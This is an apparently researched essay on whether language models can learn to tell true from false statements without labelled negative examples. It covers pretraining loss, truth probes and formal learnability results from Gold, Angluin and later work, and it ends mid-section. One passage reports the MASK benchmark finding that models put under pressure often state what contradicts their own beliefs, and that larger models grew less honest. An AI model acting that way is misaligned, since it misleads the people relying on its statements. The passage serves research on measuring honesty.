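# Can language models learn to recognize falsehood without negative examples?

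## Falsehood, negative examples and how language models are trained

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one mainly by pretraining, in which they collect a very large amount of text and adjust the program until it predicts well how each passage continues. The text includes encyclopedias, advertisements, novels, old textbooks and arguments between strangers, and very little of it is marked as true or false. Yet a model will often classify "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false when a user asks. How much of this ability can come from unmarked text affects how many examples of falsehood developers have to supply later, in honesty training.

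There are reasons to expect pretraining to fail to teach models to recognize falsehood. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI notes that pretraining attaches no true/false labels to statements, and argues that without examples labelled invalid, it is "doubly hard to distinguish valid statements from invalid ones". The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) also lists a shortage of negative examples among the causes of models' difficulty in telling fact from fiction.

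But pretraining text doesn't label misspellings either, and large models hardly ever misspell, so missing labels can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI argues that spelling follows consistent patterns, which a model can learn from ordinary text, while pets' birthdays follow none. Many of the statements people care about fall between these two cases.

### What pretraining optimises

Before pretraining begins, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure compares this output with the token that the author actually wrote. The penalty, known as the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, averaged over the text:

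$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.1 when the model gives the right token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when it gives a probability of 0.01. After each batch of text, the training procedure changes the model's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) slightly to lower the loss.

This formula does not depend on whether the text is true. Suppose 100 documents contain the words "The capital of Australia is", followed by "Canberra" in 90 of them and "Sydney" in 10, and nothing earlier in the documents helps to predict which. If the model gives Canberra the probability $p$ and Sydney $1-p$, its average loss at that point is $-0.9\log p - 0.1\log(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = 0.9$. If the counts were swapped, the best prediction would be 90% Sydney.

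Much depends here on the assumption about the earlier text. If the documents that name Sydney as Australia's capital are mostly careless ones, full of other mistakes, then a model can lower its loss by predicting Canberra after careful text and Sydney after careless text. The loss then favours a model that tracks something close to reliability, even though nobody has labelled any of the text.

The loss also lowers the probability of continuations the author did not write, whether they are true or false. Probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of "Canberra" lowers the probability of other continuations, including "Sydney" and "a planned city", even though "a planned city" would have made a true sentence.

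Pretraining produces a base model. Developers usually then do post-training, in which the model learns from demonstrations of good answers, people's preferences between answers, or rewards. This stage can introduce labels of falsehood, for example when a rater marks an answer as wrong. Public chatbots have generally had post-training, so when one rejects a false claim, the ability may come from unlabelled text, later correction, or both. Tests on base models are therefore more informative, as are experiments in which researchers train a small model from scratch on text they control.

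A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes it. These intermediate numbers are the model's hidden activations. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activations change with the input, so a researcher can feed in a true statement and a false one and compare the activations they produce.

### What is usually written and what is true

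A model that fits its training text well has learned what people tend to write. In many areas that is a fair guide to the truth. For example, people name Canberra as the capital of Australia more often than Sydney. But this guide has two separate weaknesses.

The probability a language model gives a sentence depends on much besides its truth. Rare names and clumsy phrasing lower it, and a short sentence of common words gets a high probability whether or not it is true. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, measured this effect on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Plain likelihood scored 0.73 in English but only about 0.55 in Hindi. They also asked the model to judge each statement and used the probability it gave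 the word "True". This scored 0.62 in English, or 0.74 when they divided that probability by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

The contrast method that Srey and colleagues proposed reached 0.78 in English. It scores the same statement twice, once after a description of factual statements and once after a description of non-factual ones, and takes the difference. Word frequency and phrasing affect both scores similarly, so their effects largely cancel. Some information about truth is evidently recoverable, and raw probability obscures part of it. The gain is modest, however, and does not hold in every language. Averaged over all eight languages, the contrast method and the normalised "True" score both score about 0.69.

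The other weakness is that people sometimes write a falsehood more often than the truth, as with common misconceptions. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, recount that on TruthfulQA, a test built around plausible misinformation, larger models at first did worse than smaller ones because they repeated misconceptions more faithfully. Even larger models later reversed the trend. As models get better at predicting text, their answers can evidently become less truthful before they become more truthful.

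Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested this tension in base models, using checkpoints saved at many points during the pretraining of OLMo3. Each prompt began with obviously true or obviously false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", together with the correct verdicts. The test claims were surprising truths or popular errors, which a model will misjudge if it goes by what sounds true. One of the surprising truths was that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there.

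Performance jumped up and down between checkpoints, even while scores on standard benchmarks stayed stable. So more pretraining does not reliably improve a model's ability to tell true claims from plausible ones. The examples in the prompt were labeled, but the labels fit "true" and "sounds true" equally well, and nothing in the prompt indicated which of the two to apply to new claims.

### Three kinds of training text

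A positive example is an item given to the learner as a member of the set it is supposed to learn. A negative example is an item given with the information that it lies outside the set. Both terms depend on which set is meant. OpenAI describes pretraining text as positive examples of fluent language, and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is a positive example of English. If the set is true statements, the same sentence is an unlabelled falsehood, meaning a false statement that appears in the training text with nothing to mark it as false. It becomes a negative example only once the learner also receives the information that it is false.

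Arguments about whether models need negative examples often run together three conditions. Here is one tiny corpus in all three forms.

| No falsehoods | Unlabelled falsehoods | Labelled falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia. | Canberra is the capital of Australia. | Canberra is the capital of Australia. (True) |
| Australia's parliament meets in Canberra. | Sydney is the capital of Australia. | Sydney is the capital of Australia. (False) |
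| A spider has eight legs. | A spider has eight legs. | A spider has eight legs. (True) |
| Spiders are not insects. | A spider has six legs. | A spider has six legs. (False) |

In the corpus with no falsehoods, the false sentence about Sydney never appears, but neither does the true sentence "The Nile flows through Egypt". The learner can't tell from absence alone whether a sentence is false or just unmentioned, so it needs a further assumption, such as that a country has only one capital.

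The corpus with unlabelled falsehoods pairs each false sentence with its true counterpart. Researchers call this a contrast pair, whether or not it is labelled. But these four lines are useless for finding out which capital is correct, because they could appear unchanged in a world where Sydney was the capital and Canberra was not. A larger corpus may provide evidence of which version is true, because the true version may be more common or may appear alongside other true sentences. Whether real text provides such evidence often enough is an empirical question.

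Labels apply only to the sentences that carry them, so the learner still has to generalize to new ones. It could just as well conclude from the four labelled lines that sentences containing "Sydney" or "six" are false. The label's effect also depends on how the developer uses it. If "(False)" only appears in the pretraining text, it is one more token to predict, and the model still learns to predict the false sentence before it. In post-training, the developer can use the same label to make the model less likely to produce that sentence.

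Real pretraining text is mostly a mixture of true statements and unlabelled falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) write in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the technical paper behind OpenAI's article of the same name, that a training corpus "inevitably contains errors and half-truths", although their theorems make the easier assumption that it contains none. OpenAI is right that the training procedure attaches no labels, but fact-checking sites, marked exam scripts and encyclopedia entries on popular misconceptions all quote false statements and call them false. A model pretrained on the open web has therefore seen some negative examples, so its successes can't show that they are unnecessary.

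### Four abilities that can come apart

"Recognising falsehood" can mean several things. It can mean that a model gives true answers to questions, that it correctly classifies statements as true or false, that its activations carry a signal that differs between true and false statements, or that its answers agree with that signal.

Producing true statements remains hard for the best models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in economically relevant fields, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* in late 2026. The other 32% may not all be false statements, because models can also decline to answer.

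*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) builds on repeated findings that true and false statements are separated in the internal activations of large models. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared such a signal with what models generate and what they endorse. They took about 1,700 factual questions, sampled 1,000 answers to each from three models of 7 to 9 billion weights, and added the correct answer where it was missing. They scored every candidate answer in several ways, including the probability of generating it (the product of its token probabilities), the probability of "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct, and the output of a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations.

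One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Four of the six candidate answers from Google's Gemma 2 9B scored as follows.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
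| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |

If allowed to answer freely, the model would usually say BMW. When the researchers asked it to check, it endorsed all four of these answers, including the wrong ones, and gave low scores only to the other two candidates, which were also wrong. The probe ranked both correct answers highest. Gekhman and colleagues score each method by the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which it ranks the correct answer higher. Over all six candidates, free answering got 3 of 8 pairs right, checking got 5 and the probe got all 8. Across the whole study, the probe beat the best of the other methods by 40% on average, with margins from 14% for Meta's Llama to 57% for Gemma. For about 7% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

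These results are good evidence that the abilities differ, but weaker evidence about learning without negative examples. All three models had been through post-training, and the probe needed answers labelled correct and incorrect to find the information in the activations.

Whether a model's answers agree with its signal is a question of honesty, which Ren and colleagues built their benchmark to measure separately from accuracy. They first put a model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as drafting a press statement. They then remove the pressure, ask neutral questions on the same point, and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. The benchmark measures accuracy by comparing that belief with the facts, and honesty by comparing the model's statement with the belief. Among 30 models of early 2025, none was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models,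 those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). These models are now old and the rates may be a poor guide to current ones, but the results show that accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions.

Which negative examples are useful depends on whether the developer wants to teach a model to classify statements or to be honest. Classification requires false statements, while honesty requires answers that contradict what the model itself believes, which excludes sincere mistakes. Training on a large collection of labelled falsehoods could therefore make the model much better at classification but still just as likely to mislead under pressure.

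### Where the question comes from

Linguists and psychologists were asking about negative examples long before language models existed, because children learn to reject sentences that nobody has told them are wrong. English speakers say both "I gave her the hat" and "I gave the hat to her". They also say "I donated a hat to the shop" but balk at "I donated the shop a hat", an example from *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*. Pinker (1979), in *Formal models of language learning*, reviewed evidence that parents seldom correct ungrammatical speech and that children take little notice when they do. One proposed explanation is indirect negative evidence, where the learner infers that a form is excluded because it has not appeared where expected. E. Mark Gold had already proved in 1967 that a fully general learner can master far fewer classes of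 language from correct sentences alone than from labelled correct and incorrect ones. The analogy between grammar and truth is imperfect, because most of what a child hears is grammatical, so the child learns almost without negative examples, while a language model learns from text in which false sentences are common and just as fluent as true ones.

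## Theorems on learning from true statements alone

Gold studied language learning as a game between a learner and an adversary who chooses the examples. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys the forty years of research that followed. A language in this game is a set of strings. If the strings are statements and the language is the set of true ones, the game models learning from a training corpus with no falsehoods.

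1. The learner has a list of candidate languages, which may be infinite.
2. The adversary secretly picks one of them as the target.
3. At each step the adversary shows the learner one string from the target. The adversary chooses the order and may repeat strings, but every string in the target has to appear sooner or later.
4. After each string, the learner names the candidate it thinks is the target. Nobody tells it whether it is right.

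Under identification in the limit, the learner succeeds if, after finitely many steps, it names the target and never changes its answer again. The learner doesn't have to know when this has happened, and the number of steps has no preset bound.

A list of candidates counts as learnable only if a single method wins no matter which candidate the adversary picks or what order the strings come in. Without this requirement the game would be trivial because, as Lange and colleagues point out, anyone can "learn" a single language with a program that always outputs that language.

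Gold also considered a second version, in which the adversary shows every possible string and correctly labels each as inside or outside the target. This adds negative examples to the first version, which supplies only positive ones.

### Guesses that include too much

Suppose a learner sees only true statements and has to guess the full set of them. If its guess leaves out a true statement, that statement will eventually appear as an example and refute the guess. But if its guess contains all the true statements and some false ones, every example will fit, so the examples can never reveal the error.

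A learner can sometimes get around this by guessing cautiously. Suppose the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and the learner always answers "the multiples of the smallest number I have seen". If the target is the multiples of 6, the adversary might start with 18, 30 and 12, so the learner's first answers will be wrong. But 6 has to appear eventually, and from then on the learner's answer is always correct. The learner succeeds even though the examples never rule out the multiples of 3, which include all the multiples of 6.

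Caution doesn't always work, though. Suppose there are infinitely many plausible statements, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world 0, all of them are true. In world 1, only statement 1 is false. In world 2, only statement 2 is false, and so on. The learner sees true statements and has to work out which world it is in.

A learner that assumes every statement is true until told otherwise will always answer "world 0", and will be wrong in every other world. Another learner could guess that the lowest-numbered statement it hasn't seen is the false one. This works in world 7, because statements 1 to 6 eventually appear and statement 7 never does. It fails in world 0, where every statement eventually appears, so the learner keeps changing its guess to a higher number and never settles on an answer.

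No cleverer method can succeed in all of these worlds. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) explains Gold's negative result with a proof about sequences of evenly spaced integers, and the same argument works here. Suppose a learner succeeds in every world. The adversary holds back statement 1 and shows statements 2, 3, 4 and so on. If this went on forever, it would be a complete set of examples for world 1, so the learner must eventually answer "world 1". Say it does so after statement 50. The adversary now releases statement 1, holds back statement 51, and continues with 52, 53 and 54. Continued forever, this would be a complete set for world 51, so the learner must eventually answer "world 51". The adversary then releases statement 51 and holds back another.

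By repeating this step, the adversary eventually shows every statement, so the learner was in world 0 all along. But the learner has answered wrongly infinitely many times, which contradicts the assumption that it wins in every world. The proof puts no limit on the learner's memory or computing power, so a larger or better-designed learner would fail too.

A single statement labelled false is enough to identify the world, and the labels on true statements don't help here. The learner can answer "world 0" until it sees a statement marked false. If that is statement 7, the learner is in world 7. If no statement is ever marked false, "world 0" was right from the start.

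### Angluin's condition

In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact line between lists that a learner can identify from positive examples and lists that it can't. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, state the theorem in terms of "tell-tale" sets. A tell-tale for a candidate $L$ is a finite set $T$ of strings from $L$ such that no candidate $L'$ on the list satisfies

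$$T \subseteq L' \subsetneq L.$$

In words, no candidate contains all of $T$ and fits strictly inside $L$. A learner can identify the candidates from positive examples if and only if each has a tell-tale.

The learner guesses the first candidate on the list that contains every string it has seen and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. Suppose a candidate $L$, listed before the target, contains the target and other strings as well. No example will ever contradict $L$. But the target can't contain all of $L$'s tell-tale, because the definition rules out any candidate that contains the tell-tale and is strictly smaller than $L$. So $L$'s tell-tale never appears in full, and the learner never guesses $L$. The learner rejects any candidate that omits part of the target once a missing string appears, and it eventually settles on the target.

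The number 6 alone is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6. The candidates that contain 6 are the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and none of these fits strictly inside the multiples of 6. World 0 has no tell-tale, because any finite set of statements leaves out some statement, perhaps number 900 or 9,000, and the world where only that statement is false contains the whole set. If World 0 is removed from the list, no world fits inside another, and the suspicious learner always succeeds.

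A looser standard of success can also help. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) studies whether relaxed versions of the game escape Gold's negative results. In list identification, the learner may offer several guesses at once. With two guesses per step, it can succeed on the worlds above by always naming world 0 and the world of the lowest unseen statement. From some point on, one of the two is always right, but the learner still can't tell whether any of the statements is false.

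### Detecting a model's falsehoods

Karbasi, Montasser, Sous and Velegkas applied this theory to language models in 2025. They treat each candidate as a possible world, defined by the statements that are true in it. They represent the language model only by $G$, the set of statements it can output. The model hallucinates if $G$ contains even one statement that is false in the actual world.

A detector receives true statements one at a time, as the learner does in Gold's game. At each step it can also check whether particular statements belong to $G$, and then it outputs a verdict on whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if, for every world on the list, every order of examples and every $G$, all its verdicts are correct from some step onwards.

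Their main theorem is that a successful detector exists for a list of worlds exactly when a learner can identify those worlds in the limit. They prove this by showing how to build the detector from the learner and the learner from the detector.

A learner can be turned into a detector by treating its current guess as the actual world. At step $t$, the detector checks the first $t$ statements on a fixed list of all statements, and reports a hallucination if any of them belongs to $G$ but is false in the guessed world. Once the learner has settled on the right world, the detector raises no more false alarms. Any falsehood in $G$ has some position on the list. If it is 4,000th, the detector will catch it once 4,000 steps have passed and the learner has settled.

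Building a learner from a detector is harder. At step $t$, the learner takes the first $t$ worlds on its list and discards any that lack a statement it has seen. For each remaining world, it runs a copy of the detector on an imaginary language model that outputs exactly the statements true in that world. It then names the first world for which the detector finds no hallucination. The learner discards a world that leaves out a truth once that truth appears among the examples. The examples never rule out a world that has all the truths plus some falsehoods, but the detector eventually flags it. The actual world passes both tests, and only finitely many worlds precede it on the list, so the learner settles on it.

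For example, consider the worlds with at most one false statement. A model that can output every statement hallucinates in all of them except world 0, where every statement is true. As before, the adversary holds back statement 1 until the detector reports a hallucination, then releases it and holds back another. The detector therefore raises infinitely many false alarms in world 0.

One version of the paper mistakenly gives the multiples of $i$ as an example of a list for which no detector exists. Each of these candidates has a tell-tale, so the paper's theorem implies that a detector does exist. The detector can take the smallest number seen so far and check $G$ for numbers that are not multiples of it.

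### How much the labels contribute

Karbasi and colleagues also proved that a detector exists for any list of worlds if every statement eventually appears with a correct label, true or false. They present the contrast with learning from true statements alone as theoretical support for training models with human feedback.

But the proof supports that conclusion less than the theorem suggests. The detector stores every statement labelled false and reports a hallucination if any of them belongs to $G$. It succeeds because the labelled stream eventually contains every falsehood, including any the model can output. It doesn't use the list of worlds or generalize from one falsehood to another, so it misses any falsehood that hasn't yet been labelled. In practice, developers can label only a tiny fraction of false statements and need the model to recognize the rest.

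Gold proved that labelled examples are enough for a learner to identify the target in any countable list of candidates (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). The learner can name the first candidate that agrees with all the labels so far. Every wrong candidate disagrees with the target about some string, and the learner rejects it when that string arrives. Unlike the detector, this learner can be right about statements it has never seen.

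How soon the learner finds the right world depends on which worlds are on the list. If each has at most one false statement, a single labelled falsehood is enough. If the list includes a separate world for every finite set of false statements, a label on statement 7 gives no information about statement 8, and the learner isn't guaranteed to have the right world until it has seen every falsehood. Real subjects presumably lie between these extremes, since a model that learns one fact about spiders can rule out several errors at once. The theorems don't establish where, and Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples reliable detection needs.

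### What the impossibility result rules out

The negative theorem rules out a method that works in every world on the list, but not one that works in the actual world. A detector could have built-in assumptions that happen to suit the actual world, such as a preference for simple explanations, and fail only in other worlds.

Karbasi and colleagues argue that their model makes detection easier than it is in practice, so what is impossible in the model should be harder still in practice. This is fair for some of their assumptions, which give the detector unlimited time and computing power, training examples that are all true, and statements that are all clearly true or false. They also leave out prompts, which they regard as another simplification.

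Other assumptions make the task harder than the real one. The adversary may delay a statement for as long as it takes to fool the detector, but people who write encyclopedias aren't trying to fool one. The results also hold for randomly drawn examples, however, so random sampling alone doesn't remove the obstacle. The standard of success is also strict. A detector that catches 99% of a model's falsehoods would be very useful, but it counts as a failure here if it keeps giving the wrong overall verdict.

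Ordinary language also has the word "not", which makes the worlds in this example learnable. If the example includes the sentences "Statement 1 is false", "Statement 2 is false" and so on, then "Statement 7 is false" is true in world 7, and the adversary must eventually show it. The learner can win in every world by answering "world 0" until it sees such a denial, then switching to the matching world. More generally, if every statement has a negation and each world makes exactly one of the two true, then the true statements of one world cannot be a strict subset of another's. Any extra statement in the larger set would have its negation in the smaller one, so the larger set would contain both, which is impossible. Angluin's condition therefore holds, and true statements alone are enough for learning.

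This does not contradict the theorem, because a true denial is a negative example of the statement it denies. In practice, though, people only deny falsehoods that someone might believe. Many writers have explained that Sydney is not the capital of Australia, but few have said the same of Toronto. To rule out Toronto, a model has to rely on each country having only one capital. This works in the theory too, because any two different worlds then have different capitals for some country, so neither world's set of true statements contains the other's. Gold's obstacle is most serious for falsehoods that nobody has denied and that don't conflict with any known truth.

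### Producing truths without recognizing falsehoods

Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the learner's task from naming the target language to producing strings from it that the learner hasn't yet seen. The learner succeeds if every string it produces after some finite step is valid. They proved that this is possible for any countable list of infinite languages, even when an adversary chooses the order of the examples and none of them are negative.

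The worlds with at most one false statement show how generating true statements can be much easier than recognizing false ones. At step $t$, let the generator output an unseen statement numbered higher than $t$. In world 7, where statement 7 is false, every output from step 7 onwards is true because its number is higher than 7. The generator never identifies statement 7 as false, or even determines that any statement is false.

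The general method uses a similar retreat. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains that the generator builds a sequence of candidates, each of which contains every example seen so far and lies inside the candidates before it. At step $t$, the generator takes the last candidate in this sequence that is among the first $t$ on the original list, and outputs a string from it. After enough examples, the sequence includes the target. Every later candidate lies inside the target, so the generator's outputs are valid even though it can't tell which candidate is the target.

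The drawback is that the generator may draw on a smaller and smaller part of the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the early stage, when its guesses are still too broad, to hallucination, and the later narrowing to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output. They asked whether every generator has to give up breadth to achieve validity. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) and *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) both took up this question.

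Kalavasis and colleagues define breadth as the ability to output every unseen string in the target. They prove that if a learner can't identify the candidates on a list, no generator in a large class can achieve both breadth and validity for that list. The class consists of generators for which a program can decide whether a given string is a possible output. It includes any system that writes one token at a time, as language models do.

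The reason is that a learner could use such a generator to identify the target, which was supposed to be impossible. Once the generator's possible outputs are exactly the unseen part of the target, the learner can combine them with the examples it has seen and compare the result with each candidate, one string at a time. Every wrong candidate eventually shows a mismatch. Kalavasis and colleagues report that their own later work and that of Charikar and Pabbaraju removed the restriction on the type of generator, for lists that violate a variant of Angluin's condition.

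A weaker kind of breadth lets a generator omit any finite number of truths but requires it to eventually stop changing its set of possible outputs. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that generators in the same class can't achieve this either if the list is not identifiable. Without the requirement to stop changing, a generator can sometimes succeed. If at most one statement is false, its possible outputs at step $t$ can be all unseen statements numbered above $t$. This set omits only finitely many truths at any step and eventually excludes the falsehood, but it keeps losing truths forever.

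Negative examples remove the trade-off between avoiding hallucination and breadth. With labelled examples, a learner can identify the true world from any countable list of candidates, and a generator can then output every statement that is true in that world. Kalavasis and colleagues conclude that feedback after pretraining may be crucial for reducing hallucination without narrowing what a model can say. Their result concerns a very demanding form of breadth, though, and a useful assistant doesn't need to be able to state every truth. Their definition of hallucination also excludes errors copied from the training data, so the theory doesn't cover a model that repeats a popular myth it was trained on.

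### Wrong examples, pairs and a few checks

Real training text contains unlabelled falsehoods, and in the worst case a single one can make an otherwise successful learner fail. Li and colleagues show this with a list of worlds that each have exactly one false statement, so there is no world 0. The suspicious learner can identify the false statement from true statements alone. But if an adversary may include one wrong example, it can show every statement. That stream is allowed in every one of these worlds, so no learner can tell them apart.

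The damage depends on what kinds of error the adversary may introduce. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) describes several attempts to restrict these errors. Jain (1994) allowed infinitely many errors but limited how densely they occur. Mukouchi and Sato (2003) required each corrupted string to be close to a correct one. Such restrictions can make identification possible again for some lists, but the falsehoods themselves do not help the learner.

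Contrast pairs are more useful. In Li and colleagues' main model, the learner sees pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, without being told which. If statement 7 is the only falsehood, it must be in every pair, so two different pairs are enough to identify it. If finitely many of the pairs are wrong, the learner can still identify it eventually by picking the statement missing from the fewest pairs so far. Only the wrong pairs can omit statement 7, while the number of pairs that omit any other statement grows without limit.

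Pairs can also lack information that a single true statement would give. Suppose that in one world the even-numbered statements are true and the odd-numbered ones false, and that in another the odd ones are true and the even ones false. A single true statement shows which world it is, but a stream of pairs such as {1, 2} and {3, 4} fits both worlds, however long it continues. Li and colleagues prove that, when the data contain no errors, a learner can identify strictly fewer lists from pairs than from true statements. When the data contain errors, each kind of data works for some lists where the other fails. A contrast pair still contains more information than two unlabelled sentences in a corpus, because someone has already established that one of its statements is true and the other false.

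Another possibility is to let the learner ask for labels. *Language Generation in the Limit* (2025), a later paper with the same main title as Kleinberg and Mullainathan's, studies generators that may ask whether a chosen string belongs to the target. These questions extend what a generator can do if it may ask infinitely many, but not if it may ask only finitely many. Since generation already succeeds without questions for every countable list, the extra power can matter only for larger collections.

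A limited number of questions doesn't help the learner identify the worlds with at most one false statement, either. Whenever the learner asks about a statement, the adversary can answer "true" and hold back a different one. When the questions run out, the original proof applies. One labelled falsehood would be enough to identify the world, but a finite number of fact-checks may never find it. This suggests that the value of a labelling budget depends heavily on whether it goes to false statements.

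A learner can sometimes obtain negative examples without anyone labelling them. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) starts from a hypothesis that covers all the valid strings but far more invalid ones. A few random samples from it are therefore very likely to be all invalid, so the method treats them as negative examples and finds a new hypothesis that excludes them. It then repeats the process with samples from the overlap of the hypotheses found so far, and the invalid part shrinks each time. The number of samples needed per round grows only logarithmically with the number of possible hypotheses.

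For example, if a learner's hypothesis allows any of 1,000 numbers as the answer to a sum, then 99.9% of the equations it samples will be false, and the learner can safely treat a few of them as errors. But the method works only when falsehoods greatly outnumber truths. If only one statement were false, nearly all the samples would be true, and the learner would learn to reject them.

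## What changes when the examples are random samples

In Gold's game, the adversary can hold back a true statement for as long as it likes, so the learner can't conclude anything from its absence. Suppose instead that each example is an independent random draw from the true statements, and that statement 7 would have a 1% chance of appearing in each draw if it were true. The chance of not seeing it in 460 draws would then be $0.99^{460}$, or about 1%. A learner that hasn't seen it by then has good reason to think statement 7 is false.

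How confident the learner should be that statement 7 is false depends on how plausible the statement was at the start. By Bayes' rule, each draw without statement 7 multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.99. If the learner initially gave it a 50% probability of being true, that probability falls to about 1% after 460 draws. If the initial probability was 99%, it is still about 49% after 460 draws and takes another 460 to fall to about 1%.

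This is indirect negative evidence, and it depends on knowing how often to expect the statement. If statement 7 were true but made up only one draw in a million, a learner would have a 99.95% chance of not seeing it in 460 draws. The learner would need 4.6 million draws to get as much evidence as 460 provided before.

### Choosing between grammars

Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, used this kind of reasoning to learn grammars. A stochastic grammar is a set of rules for building strings, with a probability for each choice between rules, so it gives every string a probability. Horning's learner has an infinite list of these grammars and a prior probability for each. It assumes that the examples are independent draws from one grammar on the list. After seeing strings $x_1,\dots,x_n$, it picks the grammar $G$ with the highest score:

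$$P(G)\times P(x_1\mid G)\times\dots\times P(x_n\mid G)$$

The learner only has to check finitely many grammars. A grammar's score can't exceed its prior, so once the learner has scored one grammar, it can ignore every grammar whose prior is lower than that score.

One of Horning's examples compares two grammars on ten strings of a's and b's, including "aba", "abba" and "bbaba", that all have an even number of a's. The loose grammar allows any string, while the strict one allows only strings with an even number of a's. The strict grammar takes longer to write down, so Horning gives it a prior probability 256 times lower.

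The loose grammar has four equally likely options at each step (a or b, and stop or continue), so each symbol in the sample multiplies its score by 1/4. The strict grammar has only three, so each symbol multiplies its score by 1/3. The strict grammar's score rises relative to the loose grammar's by a factor of 4/3 per symbol and overtakes it after 20 symbols. By the end of the 32-symbol sample, the strict grammar is roughly 40 times as probable.

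Nobody told the learner that strings with an odd number of a's were wrong. The loose grammar allows all ten examples, as it would in Gold's game, but it assigns them less probability than the stricter grammar does, because it spreads some of its probability over strings that never appear.

Horning proved that the learner's chance of guessing any grammar but the best one falls towards zero as the sample grows. The best grammar is the one with the highest prior among those that give every string its true probability. Inaccurate priors only delay learning, as long as the right grammar's prior is above zero. Horning considered the assumption of independent draws much stronger, and noted that it fails in some applications.

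### When the learner doesn't know the frequencies

Each grammar on Horning's list comes with its probabilities, so the learner knows how often each candidate would produce each string. In 1988 Angluin studied how much learning depends on this knowledge. *Identification of probabilities* (Vitányi and Chater, 2016) describes her positive result. The learner has a list of probability distributions and a program that can calculate any probability in any of them as accurately as needed. If the examples are independent draws from a distribution on the list, the learner can identify that distribution in the limit. Roughly, it names the first candidate whose probabilities fit the observed frequencies, requiring a closer fit as the sample grows.

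But Angluin showed that if the examples may come from any distribution over the true statements, learning from random samples is no easier than learning from examples chosen by Gold's adversary. Suppose at most one statement is false. In world 1, where statement 1 is false, a successful learner must eventually become very likely to answer "world 1". Say this happens after 500 draws. If statement 1 is instead true but so rare that it has only a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in 500 draws, the learner will almost certainly see the same sort of examples. It will then very likely give the same answer, which is now wrong.

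Statement 1 will eventually appear, but an even rarer statement can then mislead the learner again, as in the proof for Gold's game. A single fixed distribution can contain an endless series of such statements, so a learner in world 0 keeps naming other worlds.

Kapur and Bilardi (1992) show in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input* that a learner doesn't need to know exactly how often each string occurs in each candidate language, only a lower bound that a program can calculate. If the examples are drawn independently, the learner can then learn, with probability one, any language on a list, as long as a program can check whether a given string belongs to a given language on the list.

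For example, suppose the learner knows that each draw has probability at least $3^{-k}$ of being statement $k$ if that statement is true. After $t$ draws, the chance that a true statement $k$ is still missing is at most $(1-3^{-k})^t$. The learner treats a missing statement as false only when this bound is below $1/t^2$. It names the world of the lowest-numbered statement it treats as false, or world 0 if there is none.

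In world 7, statement 7 meets the standard after about 47,000 draws, and statements 1 to 6 eventually appear, so the learner settles on the right answer. In world 0, a true statement will occasionally be missing for long enough to cause a false alarm. But the standard gets stricter so quickly that the expected number of false alarms over an endless series of draws is finite, which means that with probability one they eventually stop.

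In another version of Kapur and Bilardi's method, the learner is given a ranking of the strings by frequency instead of lower bounds on their probabilities. If a string is still missing after strings ranked as rarer have appeared many times, the learner has reason to suspect that it isn't in the language.

### The simplicity prior and the ideal learner

*'Ideal learning' of natural language* (Chater and Vitányi, 2007) drops both the list of grammars and the assumption of independent draws. It assumes only that the text, written as 0s and 1s, comes from some computer program with random coin flips as input. Each sentence can therefore depend on everything before it, as in a conversation or a novel.

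Their learner uses a prior that favours simple explanations. Imagine typing random bits into a general-purpose computer $U$ and running them as a program. The chance of typing a particular program of $\ell$ bits is $2^{-\ell}$, so short programs are much more likely than long ones. The prior probability of a text that starts with $x$ is the chance that the computer's output starts with $x$:

$$\lambda(x)=\sum_{y\,:\,U(y)\text{ starts with }x}2^{-\ell(y)}$$

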